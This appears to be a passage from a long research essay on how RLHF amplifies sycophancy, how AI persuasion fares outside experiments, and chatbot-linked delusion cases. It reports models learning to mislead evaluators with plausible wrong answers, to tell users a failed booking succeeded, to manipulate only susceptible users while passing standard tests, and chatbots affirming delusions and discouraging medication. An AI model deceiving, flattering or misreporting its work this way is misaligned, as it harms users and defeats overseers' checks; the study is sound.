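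This problem has an exact solution. The ideal model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by e^(score/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 100%. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this solution to study why models agree with users' mistakes.

Suppose the original model gives a certain answer 1% of the time, the answer scores two points more than every alternative, and λ is 0.5. Training multiplies the answer's odds by e^(2/0.5), or about 55, which raises them from 0.01 to 0.99 to about 0.55 to 0.99. The trained model therefore gives the answer 0.55/(0.55 + 0.99), or about 36%, of the time.

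The penalty explains why the share stops there. If the alternatives score zero, a model that gives this answer 36% of the time averages a score of 0.71 and has a penalty of 0.50, which leaves 0.21. A model that always gave the answer would average 2, but its penalty would be 2.30, so it would do worse than if the developer hadn't trained it.

With a weaker penalty, at a λ of 0.25, the same answer's share would rise to 97%. But if the original model gave the answer once in a million times, training with a λ of 0.5 would raise that to only about once in 18,000. RLHF therefore mostly makes a model's existing behaviors more frequent. Real training only approximates this ideal, as Shapira and colleagues acknowledge, because the reward model learns from a limited number of choices and the training rarely finds the exact solution.

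The calculation depends only on the score, not on the reason for it. Raters might choose an answer 88% of the time because it is clear and correct, or because it contains a comforting mistake they overlook. Either way, the reward model learns a two-point lead, and the answer's share rises from 1% to 36%.

### Similarities to an adversarial attack

RLHF has much in common with the search for an image that fools a classifier:

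| | Attack on an image classifier | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A photograph | The original model's answers |
| Evaluator | The classifier | The reward model |
| Aim | A high score for a chosen label | A high predicted rating |
| Constraint | No pixel value may change by more than epsilon | Drift from the original model costs points |

The reward model is also a surrogate, and answers optimised against a surrogate don't always work on people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a summarising program that learned to get high marks from an automatic scoring formula by writing barely readable summaries, which no person would have approved of. An answer that exploits a mistake real raters make is more likely to work on people, because the reward model learned that mistake from people.

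The constraints differ, however, because epsilon keeps an altered photograph looking like the original, while the drift penalty keeps a model's writing close to what the original model would have written. A false sentence can be ordinary writing, so the penalty does little to prevent it. But the penalty does discourage strange inputs. If a string of arbitrary characters affected readers the way an optical illusion does, the original model would almost never write it, and it would stay extremely rare even if it scored highly. RLHF is therefore a poor way to find inputs that bypass judgment, but a better way to find ordinary sentences that people accept too easily.

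RLHF also usually optimises for the average rater. A reward model trained on many people's choices learns the mistakes they share, while someone attacking one person would want to know the mistakes that she in particular makes. Raters judge immediately, often on a single answer, so the model gets little reward for strategies that take time to work, like the one in Dezfouli and colleagues' money-sharing game.

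Finally, a developer who uses RLHF doesn't choose what the user should end up believing, whereas someone attacking an image classifier chooses the wrong answer, such as "truck", in advance. A model can also win approval without changing anyone's mind. If the reward were a measured change of opinion instead of approval, the same method would train the model to persuade, as in the experiments where a reward model picked the reply most likely to change the listener's opinion.

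### Agreeing with the user

Agreement is an easy way to win approval. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found that they adapted to the user in several ways:

- They were more positive about a poem, an argument or a mathematical solution when the user claimed to like it or to have written it.
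- They often backed down when the user wrote, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.
- They were less accurate after the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. The largest fall was 27%, for Llama 2.
- They discussed a poem as the work of whichever poet the user named, even when they could identify the real one.

To find out whether ratings encourage this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had already compared. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, then calculated which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

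Training can magnify a bias of this size. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 56% of the time, the reward model learns to score it about 0.24 points higher. If the original model agrees with a mistaken user half the time, training would raise that to 62% with a λ of 0.5 and to 92% with a λ of 0.1. These figures are only an illustration, since answers differ in many ways besides agreement.

The researchers also compared corrections of 266 common misconceptions with flattering answers that convincingly supported the misconception. The reward model for Claude 2 scored the flattering answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters also generally preferred the truth, but less reliably when the misconception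 was hard to recognise.

This test was severe because Sharma and colleagues chose the highest-scoring of 4,096 drafts for each flattering answer, and the human raters couldn't look anything up. The result shows how convincing a carefully selected falsehood can be compared with the truth. Ordinary flattery would probably be less convincing.

Optimising for ratings didn't always increase sycophancy. When the researchers used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 drafts, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repetition of users' mistakes became more common. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so ratings weren't its only source.

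Work by Shapira and colleagues helps explain these mixed results. They wrote questions in which the user believes something false, and had publicly available reward models score 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from a larger number of drafts, sycophancy increased on those questions and decreased on the others.

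Average scores can be misleading when the penalty is weak. Suppose the original model agrees with a user's mistake half the time. Every correction scores 1. Almost all the agreeing answers score 0, but one in a hundred is charming enough to score 5. With a λ of 1, training reduces the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 48%. With a λ of 0.5, it raises the share to 97%, and nearly all of those answers are the charming kind. A developer who compared only the average scores of corrections and agreeing answers would expect training to reduce sycophancy in both cases.

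More recent evidence also points to training as a cause. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models from successive stages of development. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely dropped an answer when the user objected, but every version with further training did so to some extent. When the user suggested an alternative, most of these later versions gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

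However, some of the later versions had not learned from ratings, only from imitating example answers, which is usually the stage before RLHF. Yao and colleagues also conclude that sycophancy consists of two behaviours with different origins, so no single training stage is likely to explain all of it.

None of this measures influence on a person. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed the field in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) and found that researchers had not evaluated how people perceive sycophantic answers. A user who sees an assistant apologise for a correct answer may become more confident in her mistake, or may decide the assistant is useless.

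### Wrong answers that look right

Wen and colleagues trained small language models with RLHF on two tasks and paid people to judge the answers the models gave before and after training. In the reading task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. The 35 evaluators, many of whom worked as teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the model's program worked, and they could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

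The researchers used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They didn't have enough human evaluations for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. They chose this reward because evaluators tended to write a few simple tests themselves.

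| Task | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with task-specific ratings | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, with general ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the answers were barely more correct. The evaluators were trying at least as hard. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

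The trained reading model was better at defending a wrong option. Before training, it sometimes switched sides partway through an argument or invented evidence that made no sense. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence, which included made-up statistics, was more plausible. The trained programming model wrote faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. These programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on the tests.

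The evaluators' error rate of 58.5% is worse than the 50% they would get by tossing a coin. Unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's rational judge, they didn't know how their persuader chose its arguments. They had three minutes to check each argument against a passage of several thousand words.

However, the way Wen and colleagues trained the reading model may have produced the effect. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the passages so short that, in about 86 to 88% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the right answer. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded good, and the training had little chance of rewarding correctness.

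Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general ratings, but they used a newer model that could take in the full passage and also gave the passage to the reward model. This time, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the score. When they shortened the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the score rose. So even the original pattern of higher scores and lower accuracy seems to depend on details of the setup.

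Wen and colleagues told Chandna and colleagues that the limited information was deliberate, because human evaluators often have limited information too. The original paper doesn't mention this. Chandna's team didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the other reading model, and they only partly investigated programming, where the code cut off about a third of the problems.

Wen and colleagues' study is therefore good evidence that people can accept wrong answers more often once a model has learned to sound right, but poor evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to sound right when they are wrong. The corrected experiment suggests that a model learns to answer correctly when it has the information it needs and the reward model can recognise a correct answer. The shortened passages artificially removed both conditions. Both might also be missing when a question is too hard for the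 model and its raters, which would make the risk greatest where people most need help.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that approval and misleading language increased together. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On political questions, weasel words rose by about 9.8%, empty rhetoric by 6.1%, and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression) by 4.1%. These figures describe the model's language and don't establish that readers came to believe anything false.

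### Learning which users to mislead

Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, and the model has no information about the raters. A company can also train on ratings from its users, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down clicks. Users rate answers in their own conversations, where they have often revealed a good deal about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what a model could learn from such ratings.

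The researchers began with a safety-trained Llama model that gave appropriate answers almost every time. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then trained the model to produce more of the replies that users liked, collected new ratings and repeated the process. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

In one setting, the user asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. She couldn't see the failure and gave a poor rating if the model told her about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users wanted support for harmful plans, and the model learned to give it. In a third, users were undecided about doing something risky, such as taking up smoking, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.

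At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies, which is unrealistic. The researchers then made only some users susceptible and gave the model a description of each user. The descriptions of susceptible users suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to behave badly with them and appropriately with everyone else. This also happened when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

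Training a model to maximise its average rating can teach it to treat even a minority this small differently, because the model can tell who belongs to it. Suppose a harmful reply earns one point from a susceptible user and loses one point with anyone else. If the model gave this reply to everyone, it would lose 0.96 points on average, and training would remove the behaviour. If the model gives the reply only to susceptible users, it earns a point every time, because the other 98% never see the reply and so can't rate it down.

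The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour made little difference, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Having another AI remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, this stopped the model from claiming that a failed booking had succeeded, but the model began talking users out of their trips instead.

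Standard tests often missed these changes. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored the same as the original on tests for sycophancy and toxic language, because nothing in those tests identified a user as susceptible. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. The written reasoning therefore rarely contained an admission of bad intent, though such reasoning may not reflect how a model actually produces its answer.

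The main weakness is that no real people took part. The researchers decided what the simulated users would reward, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real users would reward a harmful reply. It does show that the number could be small. The researchers also tried to reward the model over conversations of up to ten steps, which might have taught it more patient strategies, but training was too unstable. This is a limit of current training methods, and better ones might remove it.

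### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case with real users came a few months later, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the release began on 24 April and finished the next day, and that the new version not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

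OpenAI had combined several changes, including new ways to use people's feedback, the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The company believes the combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thinks the ratings probably made the shift towards sycophancy larger, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

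The new version generally did well on OpenAI's automated pre-release evaluations, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. A small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The company then promised to test new models for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when users' ratings look good. In an earlier statement, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025), it admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

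OpenAI called its account an early assessment and didn't report testing each change separately, so we can't tell how much the users' ratings contributed. It also gave no figures for how many people changed a belief or acted on bad advice. But the episode shows that a widely used chatbot can become more sycophantic while the people who try it report being satisfied. Williams and colleagues had warned of this kind of problem, though in their simulations the model behaved harmfully only towards susceptible users. OpenAI noticed the problem with the GPT-4o update within days because it was obvious and affected so many people, whereas a change that affected 2% of users might have lasted much longer.

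User ratings also give outsiders a way to influence a model. *LLM Hypnosis* reported in 2026 that one user's ratings can plant false claims in a model that learns from user feedback, and that the change affects the model's behaviour in general. A user could in principle mislead people she never talks to this way, and they would have no reason to suspect that the claim came from another user.

### Using ratings against manipulation

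The same mathematics can make manipulation rarer. Suppose the original model answers a certain request manipulatively half the time, and raters score those answers two points below the honest ones. With a λ of 0.5, training would cut the share of manipulative answers from 50% to about 2%. This fits OpenAI's account, in which the main reward signal had been restraining sycophancy until the update weakened that signal.

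Experiments also support it. Sharma and colleagues inserted a request for truthful answers before each conversation that Claude 2's reward model scored. The reward model then selected less sycophantic drafts than it did without the request. Wen and colleagues trained models directly on whether their answers were correct, and these models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong.

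Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points from any answer that agrees with a user's false belief, and calculate the smallest deduction that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with a few very charming answers and a λ of 0.5, the deduction would be 1.7 points. The method requires a program that can reliably detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer agrees only by omission. A model might also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. The researchers haven't yet tested whether their deduction preserves the other benefits of RLHF better than cruder penalties do.

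All these methods depend on someone recognising the problem. Raters can mark down an answer that uses guilt or invents a deadline, but not a false claim they believe. Giving them more time, sources to check and help from other AI systems should make the training safer. Collecting more ratings made in haste would mostly teach the reward model the same mistakes more precisely.

Training on approval is also unlikely to produce a model that can talk people out of firm beliefs. Someone who is 80% sure of something will usually prefer an answer that supports her view to one that tries to bring her down to 20%, so the reward favours moving her towards 90% or leaving her where she is. This can still do harm, especially when a chatbot keeps confirming a user's dangerous belief over long conversations. But reinforcing a belief is a different ability from changing someone's mind, which is what AI showed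 it could do against debaters and canvassers.

This protection is weaker when people haven't yet formed a view. The simulated traveller had no opinion about whether her booking had gone through, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators had never seen the passage before. A false answer then has no existing belief to overcome, so it only has to please the person and be hard for them to check.

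## Persuasion outside the laboratory

Many political campaigns and governments have tried to use AI to win votes and public support, but there is little sign that they have changed many minds, even though AI can beat champion debaters and career canvassers in experiments. One likely reason is that experimenters pay people to read what the AI writes. Outside experiments, a persuader has to get people's attention first, often on a platform someone else controls, while opponents argue the other side.

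### The Reddit experiment

The best-known test on people who hadn't volunteered for a study took place on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. A member posts an opinion, other members argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any reply that makes them reconsider or modify it. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers secretly posted AI-written replies there.

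According to their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers first excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies used only the post itself. Personalised replies also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o trained on earlier replies that had won deltas. For each post, the AI wrote 16 drafts, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and the account posted the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

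| Author of the reply | Replies that won a delta | 95% confidence interval | Percentile among all users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 99th | 98th |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 98th | 96th |
| AI, trained on successful replies | 9.0% | 5–14% | 88th | 75th |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% | – | – |

The percentiles compare the AI with users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The experts had also won at least 30 deltas before that year. Personal information made little or no difference, as in most of the experiments on political persuasion.

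The AI's lead over human users is large, but part of it may come from which posts the AI answered, because the researchers randomised only the kind of AI reply and not whether an AI or a human replied. They also left out posts that later disappeared from the forum, which cut the sample from 1,061 to 478. If posts were more likely to disappear when the people who wrote them never came back to discuss them, this exclusion would raise the AI's success rate.

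Press reports give some idea of how much this could matter. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas. That is 7.7% of comments, nearly three times the human rate but less than half the rate reported in the abstract for generic replies. Some comments were probably follow-ups in the same discussion, which would make this figure too low. Dividing the deltas by the 1,061 posts instead gives about 13%.

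The forum is also an unusually favourable place to persuade people, because its members have asked strangers to argue with them and a delta can mark a small change of view. In an example from the abstract, a poster gave a delta to thank someone for raising considerations the poster had overlooked.

Some of the replies were also deceptive. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Inventing such experiences is manipulation, and the abstract doesn't separate these replies from the others, so we can't tell how persuasive the arguments were without it.

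The forum's members hadn't agreed to take part and didn't know that they were talking to an AI. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and a researcher reviewed every comment for harmful or unethical content, but the AI still used false identities. The moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers told them. Ho (2025) reported that Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and 404 Media later wrote that the company was making formal legal demands.

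The researchers then scrapped the study. Only a short abstract remains, written while the experiment was still running, and without a peer-reviewed paper, others can't check how the missing posts affected the result. The abstract is reasonable evidence that an AI can write replies that people on a debating forum find convincing, but the exact percentile deserves little weight. The researchers also suggested that their result was close to thresholds that experts associate with existential risk, but outperforming nearly all the users of one forum falls far short of that.

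### Elections and influence campaigns

Tadepalli argued in November 2026 that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments has not appeared in the real world. He limited this claim to AI that communicates information and opinions directly, because that is what the experiments measure. The claim does not cover, for example, an AI that chooses what a social media platform recommends.

Part of his evidence is the 2026 midterm elections in the United States, where campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of this and lost heavily. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the same total, more than 3,000 times the 2024 amount. But *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races in Kansas, Iowa, Michigan, Nebraska* (Wesleyan Media Project, 2026) puts spending on all political advertising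 at over $7 billion, so AI-generated ads accounted for less than 3% of it.

These ads are also weak evidence about the ability the experiments measured. UA.News' *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US* describes nearly 300 ads that campaigns had created or altered with AI, including a fake video of New York's governor, Kathy Hochul. Even an effective fake video can't answer a viewer's objections. According to UA.News' *US identifies 220 political ads created partly with AI* (2026), a New York University research centre thought such ads were probably better at raising money or mobilising supporters than at changing people's choice of candidate.

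Tadepalli also reasons that if the ads had worked, Republicans would have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This comparison could reveal only a very large effect. Vargiu and Nai estimated that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. If the AI ads contributed in proportion to their cost, their effect was less than 0.03 points. Even if each dollar was ten times as effective, the effect would be less than 0.3 points, too small to detect given a four-point polling error.

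Text messages are a better test because they allow a conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns that gave a language model approved material and had it text voters, sometimes to change their minds. One firm sent more than 3 million texts, which led to more than 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2%. Tadepalli cites another campaign in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied, and only 10 to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

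Such low response rates would make even a very persuasive AI ineffective. In the experiments before national elections, about one in 25 Americans and roughly one in ten Canadians and Poles changed the candidate they said they would vote for, the psychologist David Rand said in AFP's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 1,700 reply. An AI that persuaded everyone who replied would change only 1,700 votes. At the American rate it would change 68, and at the Canadian and Polish rate 170, compared with 4,000 and 10,000 if all 100,000 had taken part.

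An ordinary ad may therefore have a larger total effect than the AI conversations. Rand told Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that a conversation with the AI had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political ad. By that estimate, 1,700 conversations have about the same effect as showing an ad to 5,100 to 6,800 people, and a campaign can show an ad to far more people than that without anyone having to reply.

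The evidence on foreign influence campaigns is older. In 2024, OpenAI published its first report on operations that used ChatGPT. None of the five cases scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far a campaign spreads beyond the accounts that started it. Tadepalli adds that many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

That is good evidence that those five campaigns failed, but the models were much weaker than the ones that beat debaters in 2026. A company can also report only the campaigns it catches, and these may be the clumsier ones. The Zurich researchers write that in four months no one on the forum suggested that AI might have written their accounts' comments. Tadepalli mentions hundreds of fake accounts that argued for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China, and he doubts that they changed anyone's mind. He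 may be right, but he gives no measurement of their effect.

His evidence makes it unlikely that AI persuasion moved millions of votes in 2026. We would also expect this evidence if the laboratory results are correct but hardly anyone outside the laboratory stays to talk.

### Persuasion as a broader skill

Linch's estimate, written for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, goes beyond conversation to include deception, building relationships, attracting attention, persuading the public and founding new ideologies. On this definition, he thinks current AI falls somewhere between the median person and the median professional, such as a typical salesperson selling or a diplomat negotiating.

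This is compatible with AI being superhuman at typed debate. A brilliant debater who can't find an audience or keep a client's trust for a year would also be a mediocre persuader overall. However, Linch's estimate relies more on his general impression of real-world effects than on the experiments, and those effects depend on how often people use AI to persuade as well as on how good it is. When a West Virginia voter asked ChatGPT for help with his ballot, it replied that it shouldn't try to manipulate his political views, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). A system that mostly avoids persuading people will have little visible effect, however capable it is.

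Linch also suspects that laboratory tests understate what AI can do. He compares the Reddit result with an OpenAI test in which contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. He describes the Reddit system as GPT-4o at the 98th percentile of real users, but the abstract lists GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 for those replies, and the 98th percentile for personalised replies was among experts. More importantly, the OpenAI percentile is based on ratings of argument quality and the Reddit percentile on how often replies won deltas, so the gap between them may not mean that the laboratory test understated what AI can do.

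His other point about Reddit is stronger. People who use AI to do serious harm will have it lie, so an experiment with invented identities may be a more realistic guide to misuse than one that forbids them.

Simon argued in September 2026 that persuading someone is easier than getting their attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods, including the cost of reaching people. A campaign with $1 million could therefore persuade 13,000 to 21,000 voters with AI instead of 10,000. That would matter in a close election, but the saving is modest given that AI writes almost for free.

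Simon's summary of the experiments is mostly accurate, though he reports fewer participants in the largest study than Hackenburg and Tappin do. The government researchers at the AI Security Institute who worked on that study are also cautious. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the real-world impact of persuasive AI as uncertain.

In a separate essay, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon worries more that AI will gradually erode trust in institutions. Such an effect could be large without helping either party, so election results would be a poor way to detect it.

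### Attention, access, rivals and distrust

Few people respond to campaign texts, which limits a persuader who has to start the conversation, but many people now start conversations with chatbots themselves. The West Virginia voter, a 40-year-old graphic designer, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. According to Pew Research Center survey figures cited by NPR, about half of American adults use chatbots and about 42% of those users search for information with them, which is roughly one adult in five. Rafael Batista, who studies how AI affects people's view of the world, warned that a chatbot might select information that supports a voter's existing leaning, making the voter more confident but no better informed.

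The difficulty of getting attention therefore protects people from strangers more than from the company whose chatbot they already consult. It also gives outsiders a reason to influence what that chatbot tells people. Marketplace describes a man running for a transit board near Denver in an election that chatbots didn't recognise. He created profiles for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election reference site, so that the site would list the election. Consultants now advise candidates to appear on other sites that chatbots use, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. This candidate gave voters accurate information, but others could use the same approach to spread false claims.

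A platform's owner can also obstruct an AI persuader by removing it for breaking the rules. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a forum summary of press coverage, reports that Reddit's spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 Zurich accounts. If that is right, automatic filters stopped most of the accounts even though the people reading them noticed nothing. Such filters reduce how many people an AI can reach, but they don't make it less persuasive to the people it reaches. They also don't restrict a company that runs its own chatbot.

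Rival persuaders can cancel much of an AI's influence, but in most experiments only one side argues. In the earlier example, an AI raised a person's opinion from 40 to 52 by adding five considerations to the 20 she already had. If an opposing AI then adds five that score zero, her opinion falls to about 43, a net shift of about 3 points instead of 12.

This protection depends on someone arguing the other side. Elections guarantee that, but the company treasurer whose AI privately warns her about her bank may never hear from anyone who knows the warning is false. The rivals also have to be about equally good. Competition will not restore the balance if one side has a much better AI or is the only side a person listens to.

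Distrust of AI seems to protect people less than one might expect. An AI label didn't make written messages less persuasive in the experiment that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. In the election experiments, people changed their minds in conversation even though, AFP reports, the researchers had told them they would be talking to an AI. But those experiments didn't test whether the conversations would have been more persuasive without that warning.

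Distrust may matter more before anyone starts reading. The participants in these experiments had already agreed to take part, whereas a voter who sees that a text comes from an AI can delete it. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the political texting business said that campaign texts are annoying and that AI won't improve them. Voters may also punish a campaign for using AI. In a survey reported by UA.News, 73% of respondents considered AI-generated images or videos in political advertising unacceptable, and 95% objected to a video that made an opponent appear to say something they hadn't. But voters can object to the use of AI only if they know about it, and just 27% of the 220 AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project had found by then carried a label.

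### How developers classify the risk

AI companies disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the most severe risks. OpenAI originally rated its models on persuasion, as well as on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and the ability to act autonomously, under its Preparedness Framework, a policy for testing models for such risks. The highest persuasion rating was for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category. It said it would deal with the risk through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse, including influence operations.

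Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold for this risk if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale.

OpenAI's old top rating concerned how far a model could influence almost any individual, and no published experiment has shown influence close to that level. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns total harm, which also depends on how many people rely on the model. To judge whether a model has crossed that threshold, the company has to measure how persuasive the model is and predict who will use it and for what.

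## Long conversations, delusion and dependence

Some chatbot users have changed their beliefs far more than anyone in a persuasion experiment. Over days, weeks or months of conversation, they became convinced that they were prophets, that the chatbot was conscious, or that a dead relative was speaking through it. The press calls these cases "AI psychosis", though *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, notes that this is not an established diagnosis. Psychosis is a state of losing touch with reality, often with delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly despite clear evidence against them. Of the ways chatbots influence people in ordinary use, these cases most resemble hypnosis, because absorption and attachment seem to matter more than the reasons the chatbot gives.

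### Three patients

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history. He took magic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept a total of about five hours over six nights while talking intensely with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). He came to believe that his brain had become perfect and that scientists should study its link with AI.

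The chatbot gave him some sensible advice, such as to sleep and not to leave his job without a plan. But it also told him he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it suggested he had the insight that people with mania usually lack. It discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, and he refused it. Doctors detained him, and his beliefs faded over two weeks of treatment. He recovered after a further six weeks in a private hospital. He later wrote that years of reliable help at home and at work had led him to trust the chatbot, and that he had ignored his family, friends and doctors.

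*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with a history of social anxiety who already believed, when he started treatment, that online media contained coded messages for him. After six weeks he had hardly improved, and his clinicians learned that he was spending several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah. It repeatedly agreed with him that all chemicals are poisons and encouraged him to skip his medication. The clinicians switched him to monthly injections and agreed with him on a plan to delete the chat history, turn off the chatbot's memory and use it only briefly. Over about three months his delusions weakened, and he began to complain that the chatbot had misled him.

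*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through ChatGPT. She did have depression, anxiety and ADHD, according to Shah and Morrin. Live Science reports that the chatbot mentioned "digital resurrection tools" and became more affirming as the night went on, telling her that she was "at the edge of something". Doctors diagnosed an unspecified psychosis. A summary by Innovations in Clinical Neuroscience lists lack of sleep, heavy chatbot use and treating the chatbot as godlike among the possible risk factors.

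### How the loop works

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) proposes that user and chatbot strengthen each other's false statements. The title refers to a rare condition in which two people come to share a delusion.

1. She asks the chatbot whether they could be plotting against her.
2. The chatbot, which training on human approval has made inclined to agree, calls her suspicion reasonable and suggests other signs to look for.
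3. She finds some, as almost anyone would, and comes back more convinced. The chatbot's earlier replies are still part of the conversation, so it continues the same story.
4. She spends more evenings with the chatbot and fewer with friends who might offer an innocent explanation. If they do disagree with her, they seem less understanding than the chatbot.

A model pursuing a goal would work differently from the chatbot in the loop, which only has to agree while the user's own ideas determine where the conversation goes. The AI that turned the politician against her adviser had chosen the belief in advance and would have had to overcome any resistance.

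*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a chatbot whose only goal is to agree with its user. The user starts 50% sure of a claim that is in fact true. In each round she states an opinion, and she is more likely to state the one she currently believes more strongly. The chatbot then has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and tells her about one. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, while a sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports what she just said, making it up if necessary. She updates her belief by Bayes's rule, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

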